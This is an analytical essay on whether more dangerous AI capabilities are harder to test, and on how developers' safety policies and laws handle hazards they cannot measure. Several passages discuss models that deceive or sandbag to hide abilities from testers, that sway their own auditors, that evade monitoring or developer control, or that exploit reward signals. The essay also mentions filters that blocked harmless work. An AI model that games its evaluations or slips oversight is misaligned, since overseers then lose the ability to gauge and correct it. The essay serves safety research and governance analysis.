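| Help with known biological agents | 2: laboratory samples pass or fail | 0: over a year and $1.9 million | 1: quizzes often, trials rarely | 1: harmless substitutes only | 1: real bench work, no weapon | 5 |
| Strategic deception | 0: the motive stays hidden | 2: automated scenarios | 0: a model could fool every run | 2: staged lies hurt nobody | 0: the model may know it is staged | 4 |
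| Long-term planning | 0: experts disagree | 0: the real answer takes years | 1: only in simulations | 2: asking for a plan is legal | 0: simulated markets don't fight back | 3 |
| Novel weapons | 0: nobody builds the design | 1: days of work by scarce experts | 1: new plans, same few graders | 0: a treaty bans the real test | 0: a plan on paper | 2 |

These grades are judgements, and changing one of them by a point would tie two neighbouring capabilities. Adding them up also treats the five questions as equally important, which makes deception look easier to check than it is, because a cheap, legal test is of little use if the model can pass it at will. The two ends of the order are more secure than the middle, since no reasonable regrading would put novel weapons above hacking.

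### Persuasion: good measurements of a disputed harm

Persuasion is a useful test case because researchers can measure changes in opinion very well but still disagree about the danger. In a typical experiment, people rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talk to a chatbot instructed to change their minds, and rate the statement again. A control group has no persuasive conversation. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings.

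Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran this experiment with 76,977 people in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 2025). Chatbots told to supply facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for those told only to be as persuasive as they could. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point. The samples were large enough for the researchers to measure even small differences between methods.

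A later series of experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who were paid to research the issues in advance. The debaters moved participants' opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved them by 12.9. The advantage seems to come from how much text AI can produce, because an AI limited to human speed and message length did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen to 1.9 points.

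Model rankings also seem fairly stable. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared seven models on two issues and found that Claude models were generally the most persuasive and Grok was consistently the least.

All of this concerns opinions, and the link from opinions to actions is weaker than one might expect. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that talking to an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. But the methods that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 experimental conditions in one study and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in another.

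Those correlations are weak evidence by themselves. With eight strategies, a correlation has to reach about 0.71 to be statistically significant, and the strategies' effects on signing ranged only from 16.2 to 23.7 points, which left few differences to explain. It is more telling that supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of the eight at getting signatures.

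The gap grows when nobody pays people to discuss politics. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot and gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's view on universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used a normal chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

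The single conversation shifted opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, and the eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted them by 0.034. In a hypothetical referendum, those shifts would be about 21 percentage points and 1 percentage point, and the smaller one is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Four in ten people in the covert group never encountered the argument, even though the researchers had added features to encourage conversations about the economy. Limited exposure doesn't fully explain the small effect, because the estimated effect on people who did encounter the argument was still only 0.068 standard deviations. People in the covert group also rated the chatbot as more biased than the control group did.

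Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the threat to democracy. That seems right for a company that slips arguments into ordinary chats. The result is weaker evidence about a campaign that gets voters into long political conversations, or a developer that trains a model to persuade, because the researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions and deliberately kept them restrained.

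Knowing exactly how many votes AI moved wouldn't settle how much harm it had done. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that persuasive AI could concentrate influence among those who control the best models, or help small charities compete with rich rivals. It could leave citizens better or worse informed, depending on how accurate it is and what it replaces. Two people could accept every number from these experiments and still disagree about whether persuasion belongs on a list of catastrophic risks. OpenAI removed persuasion from the abilities its safety framework tracks.

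### Reasons to expect a link

CSIS notes that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce classified networks, military systems or real crises, and argues that after the recent escapes testers should not attempt a perfect copy. As the potential harm grows, testers have to replace more of the steps leading to it with harmless substitutes, and each substitute makes the result less certain.

New threats also have no track record. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks in three rounds, showing them each other's answers between rounds. Experts can base estimates of cybercrime on past cases, but they disagreed more about risks such as misalignment, where an AI pursues goals that conflict with people's, because there is no historical rate to use. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that no one can anticipate every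 route to extreme harm from AI, and testers can't check a route that nobody has thought of.

Some capabilities also make testing less reliable. A model that is good at deceiving its overseers can hide that skill and others. Persuasion could have a similar effect wherever people do the grading, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a misaligned AI might sway the people who audit it. In their experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt it had lied. The participants were members of the public talking about politics, and specialists should be better at spotting errors in their own field. But on the tasks that are hardest to check, even specialists have to rely partly on the model's own account of why its plan would work.

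This last argument is the most convincing because it gives a reason why danger itself would make checking harder. The argument about rehearsal shows only that testers can't observe the final harm, and they may just need to know whether a model has the ability. OpenAI didn't have to let Astra shut down a power grid to learn that it could break into well-protected software.

### Reasons to doubt it

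Hacking is the obvious counterexample, if it can be catastrophic. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) argues that it can, and that both AI safety researchers and military ethicists have underestimated the risk. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study estimated a 21% chance that AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks will cause a catastrophe by 2030, assuming no new precautions. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. The estimate covers biological and autonomous weapons as well as hacking, but a cyberattack could reach the financial threshold without killing anyone.

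Other counterexamples are capabilities that are hard to check but not dangerous. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) trains models to write short fiction, a task with no answer key. Tasks are often hard to check just because people want different things from them.

A link could also appear because people rate hazards as dangerous when nobody has tested them. The figures from Saeri and colleagues are averages, which a few very worried people can raise a lot. If nine experts put a risk at 2% and a tenth puts it at 82%, the average is 10%. A good test might persuade the tenth expert to agree with the others, and the average would fall to 2% even though the hazard itself hadn't changed. The experts did disagree most about the chance of extreme outcomes. They also rated only risks in their own fields, and some had volunteered for the survey, so the panel may have been more worried than experts in general.

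Two of the tests already described made a hazard look smaller. Forecasters lowered their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak after seeing how novices did in the laboratory, and covert persuasion had about a tenth of the effect of an open conversation. But testing can also raise an estimate, as when OpenAI put Astra in its top category for hacking. Experts may therefore overestimate or underestimate a hazard that hasn't been tested, and a correlation between their ratings and checkability can't show which has happened.

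### Severity within each domain

Comparing hacking with biology may be misleading because people tend to compare different levels of harm. They think of hacking as one program breaking into one machine, and of biology as a new pandemic. In both domains, testers can check some capabilities fairly well but not others.

| Domain | Easier to check | Worse, and harder to check |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | One exploit on a spare machine | An attack that shuts down a country's infrastructure |
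| Replication | One copy on an open server | Copies that survive an organised hunt |
| Biology | A laboratory technique for a known virus | A weapon based on a novel one |
| Persuasion | A changed answer in a survey | A changed election |
| Deception | A false report of test results | An aim that stays hidden for years |
| Planning | A week of software work | A ten-year bid for power |

The capabilities in the right-hand column are harder to check for similar reasons in every row. The outcome takes longer, depends on more people who can react, and has fewer precedents. Testers can also legally carry out less of the task. On most of the five questions, a national cyberattack is no easier to check than a novel weapon, because nobody is allowed to shut down a country's hospitals to measure how quickly engineers restore them.

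For the most dangerous capabilities, even the size of the harm is largely guesswork. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) puts the cost of an AI-engineered pandemic at about $120 trillion. Part of that estimate comes from assuming a death rate like the Black Death's and counting $50,000 per death. For a conflict between the United States and China that an AI sets off, it averages two existing estimates to get $5.5 trillion, with a range from $1 trillion to $10 trillion. These estimates are useful for comparing scenarios, but no test of a model could confirm them.

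The view that more dangerous capabilities are harder to check is the best supported of the three possibilities, although it is partly true by definition. If severity means how far events have moved from a model's output towards mass harm, more severe outcomes will always be further from anything a tester can observe. There are also exceptions, such as software exploits. A flaw in a browser that billions of people use is far more dangerous than the same kind of flaw in an obscure program, but checking an exploit takes the same few seconds for either.

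Some domains are harder to check than others, even after allowing for severity. Checking even the easiest biological capabilities takes a laboratory and several weeks, and checking the easiest forms of deception still leaves the motive unknown. The easiest hacking capabilities are the most checkable of any in the six domains, which is partly why testers know so much more about hacking.

### How little seven cases can prove

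A rank correlation measures how closely two orders agree, from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones. To calculate the usual version, Spearman's, one takes the gap d between each hazard's two ranks, squares it and adds up the results. With seven hazards, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [7 × (7² − 1)] = 1 − Σd² / 56

With seven cases, a rank correlation must reach 0.786 to be significant at the 5% level, according to a University of Washington table of critical values. The threshold is 0.714 if the researcher decided in advance to look only for a positive link, according to the University of York's *Upper Critical Values of Spearman’s Rank Correlation Coefficient Rs*.

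The table below ranks the hazards by how hard they are to check, using the totals from the first table, and by two measures of danger, worst case and nearness. The worst-case order starts with novel weapons because people might have no immunity or treatment. Abilities that could help an AI take and keep control come next, and persuasion comes last because opponents can argue back. The nearness order starts with hazards that already occur outside the laboratory, such as semi-autonomous hacking, and ends with weapons that no model is known to have helped anyone build.

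| Hazard | Hardest to check | Worst case | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel weapons | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Long-term planning | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Strategic deception | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Known biological agents | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Replication | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Hacking | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| **Sum of squared gaps from the first column** | | **12** | **98** |
| **Rank correlation** | | **0.79** | **−0.75** |

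The more dangerous hazards are harder to check when danger is ranked by worst case, though the correlation is barely significant. Ranking by nearness almost reverses the relationship. Both rankings are defensible, but neither result is robust. For example, someone who thinks a national cyberattack could do more damage than an outbreak of a known disease would swap hacking and known agents in the worst-case column. That swap raises the sum of squared gaps to 18 and lowers the correlation to 0.68, which is no longer significant.

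The capabilities could also be ranked by likelihood, but nobody has good enough estimates to do that. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) scores different routes to catastrophe but warns that its scores don't translate into probabilities. The survey by Saeri and colleagues can't be used for the ranking either, because its categories are too broad. One combines cyberattacks with weapons of every kind, and another combines deception, persuasion, weapons development and self-replication.

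How dangerous a risk appears in the survey depends on how danger is defined. Experts gave dangerous AI capabilities and competition between developers the same average severity, 3.49 out of 5, but put the chance of catastrophe at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for competition. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth when they named their top concerns and twentieth when they rated severity.

By a rough calculation, a true correlation of 0.5 would reach significance less than one time in five with seven hazards. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 30 independent hazards. Adding hazards would help, but less than their number suggests, because they are rarely independent. For example, a model that can carry out long plans may also be better at deception. Someone who tries three definitions of danger also has up to a 14% chance of finding a "significant" result by luck, if the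 three are independent. When one person assigns both sets of ranks, their view of which hazards are frightening may affect both.

### When easy checking makes a hazard arrive sooner

Training may push the relationship in the opposite direction. If Wei's law is roughly right, abilities improve fastest when developers can check them, so the dangerous abilities that testers measure best may also arrive first. CSIS gives this as one of two reasons cyber threats are appearing sooner than others, the other being that hackers can do all their work online.

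Easy checking also helps a model while it works. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes models writing and running their own tests for a program, then fixing whatever fails, so that a mistake rarely ruins the project. It estimates that in early 2026 the 50% time horizon on such tasks, when they needed no new ideas, was about 20 times longer than on METR's tasks. The estimate rests partly on one researcher's trials with tasks he doesn't name, so the exact multiple deserves little weight. The explanation of how testing helps is more persuasive, and it applies directly to hacking. A model can check whether its exploit worked and try again if it failed, whereas a model advising a novice in a laboratory may never receive the results of the experiment.

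A good measure of persuasion can also be used to train models to be more persuasive. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used more than 56,000 conversations to train a second model to predict which reply would change someone's opinion most. They then had chatbots generate at least 12 possible replies at each turn and send the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, which matched or beat the much larger GPT-4o. Across the experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Increasing persuasiveness required only a reliable measure of opinion change, so the researchers didn't have to resolve the dispute over social harm.

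The dangerous capability that is measured best can therefore also be the most pressing. This would be less certain if training on checkable tasks also improved skills that are hard to check, because the other dangerous capabilities might then be nearly as pressing and much less visible.

The evidence is mixed. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) trained a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7 Code, on 1,700 coding tasks and improved its scores on all six outside benchmarks, by 4.7 to 20 points. One benchmark consists of software projects that last several hours, much longer than any training task, and the model went from completing 1 of its 20 tasks to completing 5. That rise could be due to chance, and the outside benchmarks still consisted of software tasks with checkable results.

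Training gains seem to carry over less to tasks further from code. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) found that models trained on maths, code or both improved by 11.1% on maths and 5.8% on code, but got 0.3% worse on tasks that rely on broad knowledge. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), the scores of two models trained on the same maths data moved in opposite directions on many other tests. METR's *Research Update* (2025) suggests that a similar gap helps explain why experienced programmers in its trial worked more slowly with AI, even though a leading model could already complete automatically scored tasks of about an hour.

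Developers can also train on open-ended tasks directly, so they don't have to rely on carry-over. One way is to use a reward model, which learns to predict how good people will find an answer. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that training on ordinary chat requests with a reward model improved maths and code almost as much as training on checked maths problems. Training with an automatic checker, by contrast, soon stopped improving open-ended answers. However, models learn to exploit rewards that are based on judgement. *Rubric Curriculum RL* reports that a model trained against a fixed list of marking criteria raises its score without doing better work, and proposes using a changing set of criteria instead.

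A commenter on *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* expects AI to automate tasks that are merely expensive to check much sooner than those that are hard to check for other reasons. If so, AI may get better at helping with known biological agents before it gets better at long-term strategy.

Benchmark scores partly support the idea of a shared underlying ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds that a single number for each model predicts most of its scores, with exceptions such as models that are strong at code and weak at vision. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that tests of supposedly different abilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often ranked models in much the same order, while tests of the same safety concept often ranked them differently. A high score on code may therefore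 be a warning about other abilities, but it would be a poor guide to how safely a model behaves. The agreement between ability tests is also weak evidence about skills that no benchmark covers.

Progress on those skills could also go unnoticed. The post *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes asking 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to reproduce an AI safety experiment. Nearly every attempt before GPT-5 failed to get the whole experiment working, so the ability seemed to appear all at once. But scores on a list of 14 requirements had been improving since GPT-3.5. This was only one task, with three attempts per model. Someone could write the requirements because a correct solution already existed. No such solution exists for a novel weapon or a ten-year plan, so testers could see repeated failures while models steadily got closer to success.

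## What do safety policies do about hazards they cannot measure?

OpenAI fully tracks a dangerous capability only if it meets five criteria, one of which is that testers can measure it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy that contains its "High" and "Critical" thresholds, requires the risk to be:

1. Plausible: there is an identifiable route from the AI's ability to severe harm.
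2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of abilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: thousands of people could die or suffer grave injury, or the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. Net new: nobody could cause the same harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or nothing feasible could stop it.

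OpenAI decided that biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement met all five of its criteria. It measures these abilities before each major release and prepares safeguards in case a model crosses a threshold. It calls five other areas "research categories". It promises to study them and develop tests, and it lists a possible response to each.

| Research category | OpenAI's possible response |
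|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | Require a report on safeguards against misalignment if the model is High or Critical in a tracked area |
| Sandbagging | Find elicitation that overcomes it, or assume a cautious upper bound on the model's true score |
| Autonomous replication | Turn it into a tracked category |
| Undermining safeguards, including by deception | Show that the safeguards would still work, if the model is High or Critical in a tracked area |
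| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government |

Measurement is only one reason for this division. OpenAI judged that it had not worked out in enough detail how autonomy and replication would lead to severe harm. It put nuclear weapons in the research group because studying them fully requires classified information and because an attacker would need fissile material and special equipment. Some research categories, apparently including sandbagging, cause no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against other risks.

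OpenAI's choice of which hazards to track doesn't follow checkability very closely. Replication has clearer tests than most hazards, yet OpenAI doesn't fully track it. Novel weapons are among the hardest hazards to check, but OpenAI tracks them because they fall under its "Critical" threshold for biology. OpenAI applies its criteria to whole areas, so an area can qualify because some of its hazards are easier to test.

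This approach risks neglecting the research categories. They have no thresholds, so no test result in them would, on its own, oblige OpenAI to hold back a model. OpenAI argues that a high bar gives the most severe risks the attention they deserve, and that it can promote a category once the research has matured. The gap is also narrower than it was in 2025, because two of the responses apply only to models that are High or Critical in a tracked area, and these now include Astra.

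Persuasion was a tracked category until this version. OpenAI removed it because it didn't meet the criteria, but didn't specify which ones. Researchers can measure persuasion well, so measurability is probably not the reason. OpenAI argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It said it would handle the rest through its ban on using its products for political campaigning and its investigations of covert influence operations.

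### The rewrite OpenAI announced in August

On 18 August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in and the first evidence about Astra's hacking ability, OpenAI announced that it was replacing the framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. The new monitoring adds about 20% computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

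OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the new version yet. Its *Safety* page listed no such document among its posts from 7 October to 9 November, so people outside the company can't tell whether the new version will keep the five criteria. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level, but Astra reached that level first. OpenAI described the safeguards for Astra in a separate announcement.

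OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that aviation and nuclear power use. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and is still working on a framework to codify it. A safety case can cover a hazard that has no good test, so such a requirement could make the "measurable" criterion less important.

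### Acting as if the threshold were crossed

A developer that can't rule out a dangerous ability can apply the safeguards anyway. Anthropic has done this for known biological weapons since May 2025. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose ‘High’ Risk* that OpenAI began planning in December 2025 as though its new models could pose a "High" risk. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed Astra down and paused some work when it could not rule out Critical hacking ability, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*. The sandbagging rule in OpenAI's framework likewise allows the company to assume a higher score than the model achieved.

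The case for this approach is that restricting a safe model costs much less than failing to restrict a dangerous one. Suppose a set of safeguards costs $1 billion and would prevent a harm of $200 billion, which is within OpenAI's definition of "severe". The safeguards are worth paying for if the chance of that harm without them is above 0.5% (1 ÷ 200), so a company can justify restricting a model without thinking it is probably dangerous.

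This approach risks needless restriction. Anthropic's biology filters, for example, blocked so much harmless work that the company later loosened them. A false alarm can also last indefinitely. OpenAI could resolve its doubts about Astra by running more hacking tests, but it is hard to see what test could lower the estimated chance of a catastrophic long-term plan below half a percent. A company that applied the approach to every hazard it couldn't rule out would keep adding restrictions and almost never lift any. The approach therefore works best as a temporary measure while a decisive test is under way.

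### Arguing about overall risk

Anthropic's earlier policy tied each capability threshold to safeguards the company had to have in place before going further. Since February 2026 the policy has relied more on regular risk reports, which estimate overall risk from evidence about a model's abilities, the ways it could cause harm and the safeguards against that harm. The policy still includes thresholds such as CB-2, but they are now parts of a larger argument.

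Anthropic defends using an overall argument instead of a pass-or-fail rule by citing its experience with biology, where neither the quick tests nor the laboratory trial gave a clear answer. Such a rule needs a test with a clear result, whereas an overall argument can draw on weaker evidence, such as how models behave in everyday use, and can cover hazards with no clear test, such as hidden aims.

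The drawback is that such a judgement can be very hard to prove wrong. If a company concludes that a risk is "low", readers need to know what evidence would have led it to write "high". In a made-up example, a reader thinks a model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and the company would clear 95% of safe models. If the company would also clear 60% of dangerous ones, because it can always find a reason to discount a worrying result, its approval lowers the chance that the model is dangerous only from 50% to 39%. If it has instead committed to a rule that clears just 10% of dangerous models, its approval lowers that chance to about 10%.

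Outside review helps because a critic can challenge one part of an argument without having an alternative test, as METR did with Anthropic's staff survey. But METR's reviewers saw evidence that the public can't see, so most readers have to trust either the company or the reviewer.

### Test reports that don't explain the verdict

Companies that use thresholds also face this problem. OpenAI's framework provides for quick automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold" that the company sets in advance. An internal Safety Advisory Group can then order slower work, such as laboratory studies. But the group's finding "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so a score above the threshold doesn't determine it.

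Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices, argued in 2025 that the test reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly failed to support their conclusions. His main complaint was that the companies published strong results and then declared the model safe without explaining how both could be true. OpenAI's o3, for example, matched or beat human experts on most of the published biology tests, but the company still placed it below "High". He also thought the companies were getting less out of their models than a determined user could, and disclosing too little for outsiders to judge the size of the gap.

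The criticism shows that a reader often can't reconstruct a company's decision from its report, not that any of those models was dangerous. A company can have good reasons for discounting a quiz score, as the laboratory trial with novices later demonstrated, and some of its evidence may be too sensitive to publish. Anthropic's "notable" scores for automated biology tests are an improvement, but they don't determine its verdict on novel weapons.

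OpenAI's rule for safeguards has a similar gap. It requires them to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what that phrase means in practice. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* replies that the sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". The commentary is more convincing, because the framework describes the kinds of evidence OpenAI will collect, such as how well a model resists attempts to get around its refusals, but sets no level of remaining risk that would be too high.

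### Hazards named in law

Lawmakers can require companies to address certain hazards before anyone knows how to measure them. Companies can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must assess their most capable models for four hazards: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act also covers loss of control, since its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's control. The Act's threshold for catastrophic risk is 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, far below OpenAI's own threshold.

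These lists bring back hazards that OpenAI's criteria leave out. The company has signed the EU code, so it still has to assess manipulation even though it no longer tracks persuasion. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how it meets both sets of rules. When releasing it in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and went beyond the law in some internal practices.

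The code justifies its approach by the precautionary principle, particularly for risks where the scientific data don't yet allow a complete assessment. This helps keep those risks from being ignored, but naming a hazard doesn't produce a test for it. The code's requirement for measurable risk tiers is reasonable for hacking but much harder to meet for loss of control. A company may have to choose a convenient proxy, such as Google DeepMind's four stealth challenges, and a good result on a weak proxy could make a hazard look better understood than it is. For manipulation, the measurements are good but the harm is disputed, so the law may instead burden companies over a risk that turns out to be small.

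### A single limit for every hazard

OpenAI's most recent idea uses a general measure of model ability instead of tests for particular dangers. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by the company's chief scientist, proposes that developers use such a measure to set "common limits" and agree not to cross each limit until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI. Pachocki's example of a suitable milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought.

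The measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Developers calculate it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and before reinforcement learning. For a text of N tokens, the logarithm of perplexity is

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token given all earlier tokens)

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when models reach about 0.68 to 0.70. If he is using natural logarithms, a model at 0.69 is on average as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

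His argument directly addresses unmeasured hazards. He doesn't know what abilities will emerge in that range, and says "we may not be testing for them today". A limit on general ability would apply to them anyway. A model would also find it harder to fake a measure of general ability than a test of a dangerous skill, since the measure depends on the text predictions that the developer trained the model to make.

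Comparing models from different companies is a problem, though a manageable one. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000. If one splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,600, their losses per token are 0.77 and 0.63, and only the second has crossed a limit of 0.68. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would give both models the same score. OpenAI staff replied that such adjustments were easy and that they weren't yet making a specific proposal.

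A bigger weakness is that perplexity misses everything a model learns after pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's reply to the proposal, compares several OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1 scores 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of ability and GPT-4o only 127. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower ability score (137 against 149), so a limit could have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later.

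In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates the size of this gap. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on a combined benchmark index rose 52% as fast as for the best open-weight models overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If that also holds for closed models, a perplexity limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that it does, particularly if a limit led companies to put all their effort into later training. Kaplan worries about that shift because he thinks reinforcement learning is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend.

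Companies could also cheat on a perplexity limit. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026) suggests that a developer could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter "Z". Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and so appear to comply with the limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover, who wrote the paper, still think a limit would do some good, though less than other ways of slowing development, and that it would be harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case.

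The proposal could therefore neglect dangerous skills that come from later training, or hold back a model that predicts text well but poses no particular threat. Pachocki accepts several of these limitations, including the weak connection to tests that developers could act on, and wants to use perplexity alongside other measurements. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, Kaplan would add a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last two are among the hardest to measure.

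Even with a perfect measure of general ability, developers would know only when to stop. To start again, they would need to show that they could understand and monitor a more capable model, and OpenAI hasn't specified what evidence would be enough. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone knows, or will soon learn, how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe. He would rather limit the computing power that companies use, which doesn't require measuring what a model can do.
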